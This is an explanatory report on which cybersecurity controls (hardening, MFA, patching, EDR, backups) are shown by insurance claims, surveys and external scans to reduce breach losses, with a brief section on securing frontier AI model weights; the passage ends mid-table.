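# Which Security Controls Reduce Losses, and What the Evidence Supports Requiring of Frontier AI Developers

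## What security controls are and how their effect on losses is measured

A security control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack on an organisation's computers and data. Examples include requiring a second proof of identity at login and having a written plan for server outages. Insurers ask about controls before they sell a policy, regulators recommend or require them, and AI companies publish their own lists. *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets a voluntary minimum for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water utilities. CISA chose the goals by consulting industry, government and outside experts. It rates the impact of each goal as low, moderate or high, and rates most as high. These ratings are judgements, and they don't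 show how much less often organisations with a given control suffer breaches, or how much less those breaches cost.

### One attack, step by step

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand money for the key. Many also copy the data first and threaten to publish it. A 2025 attack on Nevada's state government shows the usual stages, and each of the main controls acts at one or more of them.

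On May 14 a state employee downloaded what looked like a common IT tool. The file carried malware that installed a hidden backdoor, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. Hardening, which means setting systems to secure configurations and removing unneeded services, can stop an attack at this point. A hardened computer may block unapproved software from being installed.

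Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that attackers got in through remote access services in 87% of the 2025 ransomware claims at the insurer At-Bay. The service was usually a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach the internal network from outside and can therefore be reached from anywhere on the internet. An attacker can log in to a VPN with a stolen password or exploit a flaw in its software.

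Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, so it helps protect an account when the password is stolen. CISA ranks cryptographic methods that resist fake login pages as the strongest form, followed by codes or prompts in a phone app, and accepts text messages only when nothing else is possible. Patching means installing the vendor's fixes for software flaws, and patch cadence is how quickly an organisation does so. The order of patching also matters, because attackers only ever exploit around 5% of vulnerabilities, according to the review article *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024). A team that patches those first gets more protection from the same hours of work. Hardening shrinks the attack surface, meaning all the systems and services that an attacker can reach, so there is less to patch. For example, a firm that switches off an old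 VPN no longer has to patch it.

By August the intruder in Nevada had set up encrypted tunnels and was moving across the state's systems with remote desktop protocol, a Microsoft technology for controlling one computer from another. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software for this stage of an attack. It runs on laptops and servers, where it records activity, flags attacks and can block them. Alerts achieve little if nobody reads them, so some organisations buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which a team watches EDR around the clock and can act on its alerts. Logging keeps records of events on systems and networks. The team can search these records, and investigators can use them to reconstruct the attack afterwards.

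The intruder then reached the server that held the state's password vault. Intruders at this stage want the passwords for privileged accounts, which carry administrator rights, because an administrator can often turn off defences or delete backups. Privileged access management limits who holds such accounts and what the holders can do with them. CISA recommends that administrators use a separate, ordinary account for email and web browsing, and that organisations review everyone's permissions each quarter.

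Before running the ransomware, the attacker packed sensitive data into a zip file, as attackers normally do to prepare for exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation). Once the ransomware has run, two controls can still limit the damage. Backups let the victim restore its systems without the attacker's key if the attacker could not reach them, so CISA recommends keeping copies offsite and offline. It also recommends testing them at least once a year. An incident response plan settles in advance who isolates which systems and whom to call. Nevada had playbooks and vendor agreements ready. It paid no ransom, restored statewide services in 28 days and recovered about 90% of the affected data, according to *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, by the governor's press secretary (Meny, 2025).

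Neither backups nor a plan can undo a theft. At Coalition, another cyber insurer, attackers both encrypted and stole data in 70% of ransomware claims. Those claims cost $299,000 on average, compared with $138,000 for encryption alone, as reported in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Some of that gap may reflect which kinds of firms attackers choose to steal from. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small or mid-sized firm where EDR largely stopped the encryption, but attackers still took health information and Social Security numbers belonging to more than 4 million people. The insurer paid $4.7 million, including $2.4 million to notify the victims. EDR would therefore look successful in this case if researchers counted encrypted networks, but not if they counted dollars lost.

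### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Insurers therefore keep two numbers apart. Claim frequency is the number of claims per policy per year, and claim severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplied together they give the expected loss, the average cost per policy per year:

expected loss = frequency × severity

A firm with a 2% yearly chance of a $200,000 loss has an expected loss of 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 a year. A control that cuts frequency by 30% lowers the chance to 1.4% and the expected loss to $2,800. A control that halves severity leaves the chance at 2% but lowers the expected loss to $2,000. If the firm uses both and neither weakens the other, the expected loss is $1,400. Judged by expected loss alone, the first control is worth buying only if it costs less than the $1,200 a year it saves on its own.

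Coalition's ransomware claims in 2025 had a frequency of 0.32% and an average loss of $262,000, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of roughly $840 per policy. Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. Among Chubb's US clients with at least $1 billion in revenue, claims fell from 15.16 per 100 policies in 2024 to 9.95 in 2025, while the average claim rose from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The expected loss per policy therefore rose from about $336,000 to about $441,000, an increase that measuring frequency alone would have missed.

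Some insurance claims don't come from breaches. Chubb describes a company that settled for around $6.5 million over a tracking pixel on its own website, a loss that involved no intruder and that MFA would not have prevented. Recorded losses can also be too low. Cameron Call, chief technology officer of a Las Vegas security company, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that Nevada's reported cost sounded low and might leave out the economic cost of the state's downtime.

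Expected loss also doesn't show whether losses are frequent and small or rare and large. A one-in-50,000 yearly chance of losing $200 million has the same $4,000 expected loss as the example above. But an insurer with 50,000 such policies would see only about one claim a year, so it would need many years of data to find out whether a control had cut the rate by 30%.

### Comparing organisations with and without a control

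Most studies of controls come down to a table with two rows and two columns. The figures here are invented:

| | Had an incident | Had no incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Without the control | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The risk ratio is the chance of an incident in one group divided by the chance in the other. Here it is 2% divided by 4%, or 0.5, so the firms with the control had half the risk. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Some publications invert the fraction and report that firms without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

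The odds ratio uses odds instead of chances. Odds are the number of firms with an incident divided by the number without one, which gives 20/980 for the first row and 40/960 for the second. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.49, almost the same as the risk ratio. The two are close because incidents are rare in this table. Suppose that 40 of 100 firms with the control had an incident, against 80 of 100 without it. The risk ratio is still 0.5, but the odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (80/20), or 0.17. A reader who mistook that for a risk ratio would think the control had removed five-sixths of the risk, when it had removed half. This confusion matters in practice because odds ratios were the most common statistic in the 18 studies that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* collected. Logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly.

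Smaller samples also make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 firms in each row of the table, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 0.29 to 0.85. With 100 firms in each row and the same rates, there would be two incidents against four, and the interval would run from 0.09 to 2.7, so the control could prevent nine incidents in ten or more than double the risk.

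### Why the control may not explain the difference

Even a precise ratio shows only an association, which may reflect confounding, where a third factor affects both the control and the outcome. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives an example from data published by the incident response firm Arete and the research firm Cyentia. Ransomware victims that used MFA paid the ransom in 69% of cases, and victims without it paid in 81%. MFA has no obvious effect on whether a firm can rebuild its servers instead of paying. A more plausible explanation is that well-run security teams adopt MFA and also prepare for recovery.

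Confounding can also make a control look less effective than it is. Financial firms invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more. Researchers can adjust for industry and size by comparing firms that are similar in both. General competence is harder to adjust for because it is much harder to measure.

Claims data are subject to selection bias because they cover only insured firms. If an insurer rejects applicants without MFA, few firms without it remain for comparison, and the insurer may have accepted those few because their other controls were strong. Differences in detection also distort comparisons. An organisation with good logging finds intrusions that another would miss, so better logging can make its security record look worse.

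Reverse causation means that the outcome led to the control. Firms often buy a control because they were breached, and a later survey can make it look as if the control caused the breach. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 20% have EDR, and it has no effect on risk. Over the year, attackers breach 100 firms, 20 with EDR and 80 without, and half of those 80 then buy it. A survey at the end of the year finds 240 firms with EDR, 60 of them breached, and 760 without, 40 of them breached. The breach rates are 25% and about 5%, so EDR appears to have raised the risk almost fivefold. Recording which controls a firm has before the period in which incidents are counted avoids this error. Insurance applications routinely do this, although a firm's answers can go out of date during the policy.

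How much these problems should worry policymakers is disputed. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that the worry can go too far, and that correlations are a reliable guide when technical understanding supports them. This argument is persuasive on whether patching works at all, since the way a patch stops an exploit is well understood. It is less persuasive on how much patching helps, because technical reasoning alone gives no figure to check the correlation against.

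### The kinds of study

Researchers have studied the effect of security controls on losses in several ways. Questionnaires can cover everything inside an organisation, from backups to board oversight, but they depend on honest and well-informed answers. External scans measure internet-facing systems without relying on the organisation's cooperation or its answers, but they miss nearly everything inside its network. Insurance claims record losses in money, and analysts usually link them to questionnaires or scans. Technology providers such as Microsoft and Google can see which of their users' accounts attackers took over, but this measures outcomes for individual accounts rather than whole firms. Randomised trials assign a security control by chance, which addresses confounding directly. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* includes 18 studies, none of which was a randomised trial. Case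 records, such as the report on Nevada, trace a single attack in detail but have no comparison group.

Expert judgement can fill gaps in the evidence, but it has limits. In *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) asked 30 security practitioners to rate 20 standard controls. Every control received a rating of effective or very effective from a majority. When the practitioners were asked to name up to three controls as the most effective, no control got more than seven votes. A regulator writing a short list most needs to know which controls work best, and the practitioners disagreed about that.

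### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Leading developers spend enormous sums computing them, but they are stored in files that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A thief can strip out the safeguards that the developer trained into it, and the developer cannot switch off or recall the stolen copy. Rule-makers fear that a hostile government or a criminal group could use such a copy for cyberattacks or to help build weapons. The EU and California have therefore written the security of advanced models into law, and the research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by how capable an attacker each could stop. Backups help against ransomware but not against weight theft, because the developer still has its weights after the theft and the harm comes from the second copy.

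## Questionnaires compared with insurance claims and reported attacks

One way to test a security control is to ask many firms whether they have it and check which of them suffered an attack. Insurance brokers can do this with records they already hold. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) combines clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims histories. Insurers already required many of the controls on the questionnaire, but mostly on expert advice.

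### How Marsh McLennan calculated signal strength

The questionnaire covers 12 groups of controls that insurers treat as minimum requirements. The analysts kept the nine groups they expected to affect how often attacks succeed. They left out backups, incident response planning and supplier management.

They then reduced every answer to yes or no, setting a cut-off for multiple-choice questions. For example, on one question about managing devices, only firms in the top band, 75% to 100%, counted as a yes. They matched the answers to US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted notices of circumstances, in which a client tells its insurer about an event that caused no insured loss. The claims came only from malicious attacks, according to *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk* (Stransky, 2024), a set of slides by the head of the company's cyber analytics team.

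For each question the analysts calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = chance of an event without the control ÷ chance of an event with it

This is a risk ratio turned upside down, so higher is better. These are the ten highest scores, with the share of firms that said they had each control:

| Control | Firms with it | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce and reapply secure settings | 96% | 5.58 |
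| Endpoint privilege management: software that limits administrator rights on desktops and laptops | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced endpoint security (an early form of EDR) | 82% | 2.23 |
| Security monitoring team with alert thresholds and central log analysis | 88% | 2.19 |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Simulated phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
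| Network intrusion detection or prevention | 88% | 1.67 |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |
| Opening email attachments in an isolated test environment before delivery | 75% | 1.56 |
| Monitoring team that also works around the clock and uses threat intelligence | 85% | 1.56 |

The scores can't be combined because firms that have one control tend to have the others, so each score already includes some of the effect of the rest. Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying them for this reason. Multiplying the top three would suggest that a firm with all of them is 36 times safer than a firm with none.

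### How solid the result for hardening is

Hardening scores almost twice as high as any other control. But 96% of firms said they had it, so the result depends on the few that did not, and the company hasn't published how many firms answered. Stransky's slides give sample sizes for a separate comparison of almost 18,000 firms, but not for the controls.

Sample size matters a lot here. Suppose that 1,000 firms answered, and that 48 of the 960 with hardening (5%) had a claim, against 11 of the 40 without it (27.5%). The signal strength is 27.5% ÷ 5% = 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1 to 9.8. If instead only 200 firms answered, and 10 of the 192 with hardening had a claim, against 2 of the 8 without it, the signal strength is similar, at 4.8, but the interval runs from about 1.3 to 18. One fewer claim among those eight firms would cut the signal strength to 2.4 and put hardening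 below endpoint privilege management.

The real rate of events was higher than 5%. Marsh McLennan puts it at 9.6% across all industries. At that rate, the interval would narrow to roughly 3.7 to 8.3 with 1,000 firms. If the 9.6% covers the same firms as the table, about 8% of firms with hardening had an event during the year, compared with about 45% of firms without it.

Configuration settings alone probably don't explain a gap that large. The question was whether a firm's tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings", and the example given was Active Directory group policy, a standard Microsoft feature for managing Windows computers from one place. A firm that answers no may have no central control over its computers, and would then struggle to patch them or install EDR. Hardening also had the highest score out of a large number of questions, and the highest of many noisy scores is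 usually somewhat inflated by luck.

Differences between industries can also produce a signal where a control does nothing. Among manufacturers, 35% used endpoint privilege management and 7.0% had an event. In education, the figures were 16% and 18.8%. In a sample of 1,000 firms from each industry, if the software had no effect on risk, firms with it would still have an event rate of 10.7%, against 13.7% for firms without it, because a larger share of them would be manufacturers. That is a signal strength of about 1.28. Marsh McLennan published no scores adjusted for industry or firm size, so scores near 1.28 deserve little weight. Industry would explain much less of the software's actual score of 2.92.

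### Patching and multi-factor authentication

Among the lower scores, a seven-day target for patching critical flaws scored 1.57, while the same target for high-severity flaws scored 2.19, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. About half of firms aimed to patch critical flaws within a week, but less than a quarter aimed to do so for high-severity flaws. The likely reason for the higher score is that this smaller group has the most ambitious security teams and probably does many other things well. Both questions also asked about targets, which firms can miss.

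The two monitoring scores show the opposite pattern. A basic monitoring team scored 2.19, while one that also works around the clock scored 1.56. Adding round-the-clock monitoring is unlikely to make a firm less safe. Differences of this size between neighbouring rows probably reflect both chance and confounding, so the table is a poor guide to which of two similar controls to buy.

MFA was not in the top ten. Requiring it scored 1.25 for remote access, 0.85 for administrators, and 0.84 for the most critical data and systems. Taken literally, 0.85 means that firms with MFA for administrators had 18% more events than firms without it. Marsh McLennan reasonably treats scores below one as showing no discernible effect, but 1.25 isn't much further from one than 0.84 is, so it could also be noise.

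The analysts then grouped the three questions, and firms that answered yes to all of them had a signal strength of 1.44, or about 31% fewer events. The company concludes that MFA works only when a firm applies it broadly. This is plausible because an attacker with a stolen password needs only one login page that doesn't require a second proof of identity. But the analysts grouped the questions after MFA had scored badly on its own, and they published no grouped scores for other controls. The 31% reduction is also far below the 99% that technology providers have reported for single accounts, partly because a firm has many accounts and attackers can get in without a password.

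### The 2025 update

Marsh McLennan repeated the analysis with newer data in 2025. Its press release, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, originally ranked EDR first, followed by logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident response planning, and did not list hardening. The version now on its website has the same date, August 27, but ranks hardening first and incident response planning fifth. It gives no reason for the change. Hardening had also ranked first in 2023, so readers of the original release would have concluded that this result had not been repeated, although it was in the corrected ranking.

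Other changes are harder to interpret. Endpoint privilege management fell from second place to below fifth. Incident response planning appears only in the later ranking because the 2023 study left it out, so its earlier rank is unknown. The questions, the attackers and the firms also changed between the two studies, and Computer Weekly cautions that a direct comparison isn't really possible.

The update is more useful on how firms use their controls. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops covered by EDR was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If the drops compound, a firm that covers all its machines would be about 27% less likely to have a breach than one that covers a quarter of them. Firms that ran EDR in blocking mode had an even lower likelihood of a breach, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Phishing-resistant MFA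 was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other MFA.

A steady gradient like the one for EDR is better evidence than a single difference between firms with and without a control, because a working control should produce a gradient. It doesn't rule out confounding, though. To put EDR on every laptop, a firm has to know about every laptop it owns, and a firm that knows this is probably well run in other ways.

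### When almost every firm has the control

Firms in the 2025 study had adopted far more controls than those in the first study. EDR adoption rose from 82% of firms to 91%, and MFA adoption reached 90% to 100%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Insurers were partly responsible, since a firm without the standard controls could struggle to get cover. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, cites a 2024 survey in which nearly all organisations that bought a cyber policy also invested in their defences.

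High adoption makes a control look weaker than it is. Suppose that MFA halves a firm's yearly risk from 10% to 5%, but only if it covers every account. Of 1,000 firms, 960 say they have MFA, but only half of those cover every account. The 480 fully covered firms have 24 events and the 480 partly covered firms have 48, for a combined rate of 7.5%. Of the 40 firms without MFA, four have an event, or 10%. The signal strength is therefore 1.33, although full coverage halves the risk. With only 40 firms in the comparison group, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5, so analysts couldn't tell whether MFA helped or hurt. They could find the difference by asking how many accounts MFA covers instead of whether a firm has it, and Marsh McLennan began asking roughly this in 2025.

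A comparison between firms also can't detect a gain that all of them share. If every firm in the example adopted MFA properly, the average risk would fall to 5%, but MFA would have no signal strength because there would be no firms without it. *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (Lerner, 2026) reports that Marsh's clients in those countries submitted 29% fewer claims notifications in 2025 than in 2024. Better controls across the market may explain part of the drop, but so may less activity by attackers, and claims began to rise again towards the end of 2025.

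A weak signal for MFA is therefore a bad reason to stop requiring it, but it does mean that checking only whether a firm has MFA will no longer separate safer firms from riskier ones.

### Why planning for a breach might prevent one

Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. This is surprising, because a response plan is only used after an attack has begun. Marsh McLennan suggests that rehearsals help teams notice gaps in their defences and get money to close them. Computer Weekly reports that the company calls this explanation possible but unproven.

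There are at least two other explanations. One is confounding, since a firm that rehearses has probably dealt with the basics already. The other is that the study counts claims, and many intrusions never become claims. A team that has practised may isolate an infected laptop within an hour, leaving the firm with nothing worth reporting. Planning would then limit the damage, as expected, but the data would show fewer events. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a record of every intrusion, including those that cost nothing, for firms with otherwise similar controls.

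The effect is also small enough that chance could explain it. Help Net Security reports that the study covered thousands of organisations. If it covered 5,000, half of which rehearse, and the others had the 2021 event rate of 9.6%, a 13% reduction would mean 209 events among the firms that rehearse and 240 among those that don't. The 95% interval would then run from a 27% reduction to a 4% increase. The press release gives no interval for the 13%.

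### The Israeli survey

A government survey avoids some of the problems of insurance data, because it can include firms that never bought a policy. In 2020 and 2021 Israel's cyber directorate and its statistics bureau sent a compulsory questionnaire to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees, and 81% answered. The survey left out finance, health, education and agriculture. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), analysed 993 of these firms. They looked at six controls that are fairly easy to adopt:

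- a strong password policy
- regular updates
- two-factor authentication
- malware detection on computers and servers
- software that the manufacturer still supports
- encryption of data, files and email

The paper's main result is that all six controls together cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42% among the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenues and use e-commerce and cloud services. These percentages are predictions from a statistical model, not observed incident rates. But in a plain comparison adjusted for size, industry and use of the internet, firms with all six controls were about 10 percentage points more likely to report an incident.

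The researchers attribute the result to reverse causation. To account for it, they used an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects attacks only by changing how many controls a firm has. Their instrument was whether a firm reported fully implementing a security guide that the cyber directorate issued in June 2017, well before the year the survey covered.

After adjustment, firms that had implemented the guide were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls and about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the six controls account for the entire difference in reported incidents, having all six lowers the likelihood of reporting one by 5.8 ÷ 15.4, or about 38 percentage points, from 80% to 42%.

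The 38-point estimate depends on that condition. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the controls a firm adopts. But a vigilant firm may have more careful staff, or respond faster to a warning. It also tends to have more controls beyond the six. The survey listed 20 in all, and firms with all six basic ones had 18 on average, against 13 for the others. When the researchers used the total number of controls instead, going from 13 to 18 lowered the probability of an incident from 81% to 58%, a fall of 23 points for much the same difference between firms. The 38 points therefore probably include some reduction caused by other precautions.

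The estimate is also imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% interval from an 81-point fall to a 5-point rise. The model subtracts the same 38 points for every firm that adopts all six controls. A small firm with none of the risk factors starts with a predicted probability of about 26%, so adopting them would bring it to minus 12%. The average may still be informative, but the figure is unsuitable for small firms.

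Gandal and colleagues reply that their estimate is, if anything, too low, because some firms will have implemented the guide after an attack. This is a fair point about reverse causation, but it doesn't address the concern that vigilance also works in other ways.

Self-reported attacks also measure something different from claims. The survey counted any attack a firm "had to handle", including failed attempts. By that standard, 46% of firms had an incident within a year, compared with 9.6% in the Marsh McLennan data. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The survey can therefore include minor attacks that insurers never hear about, but it can't show whether controls reduce losses. The answers also depend on how well each firm detects attacks.

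The researchers draw no conclusions about any single control. Their study supports requiring a package of basic precautions, but it cannot be used to rank them.

### Firms that buy security after an attack

Later work confirms that attacks lead firms to buy security. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) matched each of 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 to a firm of similar size in the same industry with no known attack. They looked up the security products of both in a commercial database, focusing on four core categories: firewalls, identity management, endpoint security and central log analysis.

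| Average number of core categories covered | 2018, before the attacks | 2022, after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that suffered an attack | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| Matched firms | 1.41 | 1.37 |

A survey of these firms in 2022 alone would have been subject to reverse causation. Two older studies of US hospitals, which Gandal and colleagues summarise, show the same problem. Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated investment made before a breach from investment made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to be breached later.

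In the 2018 column, the future victims had about as many kinds of security product before the attacks as the firms that escaped, which gives less support to the idea that buying products is enough. The sample is small and the database probably misses some products, so a modest protective effect could have gone undetected. The database also doesn't record whether a firm had configured a product well or installed it on every machine. If coverage and settings matter as much as Marsh McLennan's 2025 results suggest, a count of products would miss most of what protects a firm.

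None of these studies separates the effect of one control from the effects of others that a firm adopts alongside it. Marsh McLennan tested controls one at a time, while Gandal and colleagues adjusted for the kind of firm but treated the controls as a bundle. *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues, 2026) models several weaknesses together, linking those found in security assessments of 22 small firms to the attacks they could allow. It has no data on which firms attackers later breached, so it can help a small firm decide what to check first but can't test whether fixing a weakness lowers the risk.

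## Insurance claims compared with what is visible from the internet

Many insurers use external scans as well as questionnaires. They often buy the results from ratings firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, which grade companies' security much as credit agencies grade their debt.

### From scan to score

According to SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, a ratings firm identifies each company's internet addresses and domain names, records what it can see there, and turns the observations into scores. It can see which ports (numbered entrances where services such as websites or remote desktop accept connections) are open, and often which software version is running. Other signals come from traffic leaving the company. Browser metadata can reveal an outdated browser, and an infected laptop may contact a server that researchers have set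 up to catch such traffic.

Most of the internet still uses the IPv4 address system, which has about 4.3 billion addresses. A scanner can cover all of them in roughly 45 minutes, according to *Scanning the Horizon* (2024), a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Working out who owns each address is harder, and Gallagher Re found that different vendors often give the same company very different security scores.

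Analysts test the scores by matching them to insurance records. The best-documented example is Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, an October 2022 analysis of Bitsight's data. It covers 12,000 of the broker's clients over almost 16,000 company-years between 2018 and 2021. The analysts took each firm's scores at the start of a year and counted the malicious attacks that led to a claim or a notice to the insurer during that year. Measuring the scores first avoids the reverse causation that affected the Israeli survey. The incident rate was 2.35%, or roughly 375 incidents.

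### Patching speed and company size

Marsh McLennan used a rank-biserial correlation, which compares every victim with every firm that was not a victim. If the victim has the worse score in 60% of pairs and the better score in 40%, the correlation is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Zero means that the score doesn't separate the two groups at all. Of the 13 measures with a significant correlation, patching cadence had the strongest, followed by how up to date the firm's desktop software was. Bitsight's overall rating came behind four of its own components, but risk still rose steeply among firms with low ratings:

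| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with firms at 750 or above |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

Several of the 13 measures are not controls. For example, firms graded below A for sending spam had 2.9 times the risk of firms graded A, but spam leaving a network means malware is already inside it. The spam grade helps an insurer set premiums but is less useful to a regulator, who can't require a firm to have no infections without saying how.

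SecurityScorecard's study, which Marsh McLennan also ran, matched about 12,000 organisations to incidents from 2019 to 2021. The strongest predictor of incidents was "endpoint security", which here means up-to-date browsers and operating systems, not EDR. Patching cadence was the second strongest. Both studies therefore point to keeping software current.

Neither of these headline correlations adjusts for company size. In SecurityScorecard's data, 1.6% of firms with revenue below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those above $1 billion. This difference could make slow patching look risky even if patching had no effect. If 20% of 9,000 small firms patched slowly, and half of 1,000 large firms did so because they had more systems to look after, then at those incident rates 3.4% of the slow patchers would have an incident, compared with 2.1% of the rest. Slow patching would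 appear to raise the risk by about 60%. When the analysts split the firms by revenue, patching cadence did not rank first in any of the four bands, although some of the bands were small.

Gallagher Re accounted for company size directly by giving a machine-learning model both Bitsight's scan data and basic facts such as revenue, industry and country for 62,000 companies. These companies had made over 1,000 material claims. Revenue was the best predictor of a claim, followed by the number of internet addresses, which was surprisingly weakly related to revenue. Patching cadence was the most useful of the traditional scan scores, especially a firm's worst score over 12 months. Gallagher (2022) had found the same in an earlier study with fewer kinds of data.

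In Gallagher Re's chart of all the inputs together, however, patching cadence ranks thirteenth of sixteen. Patching may still matter, because the model can split the credit among overlapping inputs. A control's rank in such a chart is therefore a poor guide to how many claims it would prevent, and none of these studies estimates that number.

On scan data alone, the worst-scoring fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best fifth. Adding the company facts raised this to 6.93 times. Gallagher Re estimates that an insurer dropping the worst fifth would have cut its loss ratio (claims costs as a share of premiums) by 16.35%. If those firms paid a fifth of the premiums, they caused about a third of the losses, and the rest came from firms that looked acceptable. Among the better 80%, firms with excellent scores did not claim much less than firms with good ones. This gives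 some support for requiring a minimum standard, but not much for pushing every firm towards a perfect score.

### What a scan misses

One likely reason is that the better firms differ mostly in ways a scan can't detect. A scan can find a VPN login page, but it usually can't show whether EDR runs on every laptop, who has administrator rights, or whether anyone has tested the backups. It also can't show whether an accounts clerk phones a supplier before changing the supplier's bank details. Such habits matter because 52% of claims at the insurer At-Bay in 2025 began with an email, and many of those were fraud that exploited no technical flaw.

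*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* calls this a searchlight effect, in which researchers study the controls that are easiest to measure. The lack of scan-based findings on access rights or staff training is therefore not evidence that they don't work. The review also defends scans, arguing that they show exactly what an attacker sees from outside.

Scans can make a useful control look harmful. An email security gateway filters incoming messages, so it should reduce claims, but Gallagher Re's model predicted more claims at firms where one particular gateway was visible from outside. The company suspects that visibility indicates a faulty set-up. If so, the scan missed the firms that had installed the gateway correctly.

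### Old software and exposed devices

Insurers that scan their own customers have published results for specific products. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Coalition's 2023 report found that firms running end-of-life software (software the vendor no longer fixes) were 3.69 times as likely to claim. Firms with an exposed device from the network company Fortinet were three times as likely to claim, while firms with a single unresolved critical vulnerability of any kind were only 33% more likely.

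Newer figures for remote access come from Help Net Security, which reports Coalition's results for 2025, and *Next-gen firewalls, VPNs can increase security risks*, which gives At-Bay's for January 2024 to March 2025. At-Bay counted only ransomware and compared each product's users with firms where it detected no VPN. The table keeps Coalition's older figures where no newer ones directly replace them.

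| What the insurer found | How much likelier an incident or claim was | Insurer and data |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-life software | 3.69 times | Coalition, 2023 report |
| On-premises Exchange email server, revenue above $100 million | 3.6 times | Coalition, 2023 report |
| VPN login panel open to the internet | 3 to 4 times | Coalition, 2025 |
| Remote desktop open to the internet | 3 to 8 times | Coalition, 2025 |
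| Cisco or Citrix VPN | 6.8 times | At-Bay, 2024 to early 2025 |
| SonicWall VPN | 5.8 times | At-Bay, 2024 to early 2025 |
| Palo Alto VPN | 5.5 times | At-Bay, 2024 to early 2025 |
| Fortinet VPN | 5.3 times | At-Bay, 2024 to early 2025 |

The two insurers counted different events and used different comparison groups, so Fortinet's rise from 3 to 5.3 doesn't show that its devices became more dangerous. The ranking of vendors is also unstable. Cisco and Citrix had the highest ratio in this period, but SonicWall was the most targeted VPN in At-Bay's data for all of 2025.

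Such figures can go out of date quickly, as claims by email provider show. At-Bay found in 2023 that firms running their own Microsoft Exchange server had a claim frequency of 0.19%, against 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for Google's. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* covers the two cloud services but gives no new figure for Exchange. In 2024 Google's customers had 29% fewer email claims than average and Microsoft's had 13% more, so Microsoft's customers claimed about 1.6 times as often. But Google's rate had tripled in a year while Microsoft's had risen by 65%, which implies a ratio of almost 3 the year before. A rule that favoured Google because of the earlier ratio would have reduced claims by much less than that ratio suggested.

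### Why a share of victims is not an effect

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years of data. Its best-known results describe victims:

- A VPN was the entry point in 73% of ransomware claims with a known entry point in 2025, up from 38% in 2023.
- A SonicWall device was present in 86% of attacks by Akira, the criminal group behind more than 40% of the year's ransomware claims.
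- 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product.
- The only Akira victims that escaped full encryption had EDR with round-the-clock MDR.

At-Bay sells MDR, and the report advertises it, so the company has a commercial interest in the last two results.

The EDR figure sounds like bad news for EDR. But to know whether EDR helped, we need to know how many of the firms that Akira did not hit also had it, and At-Bay doesn't give that number. Suppose that an insurer has 10,000 policyholders and 100 of them become victims, 60 with EDR and 40 without:

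| Policyholders with EDR | Risk with EDR | Risk without EDR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
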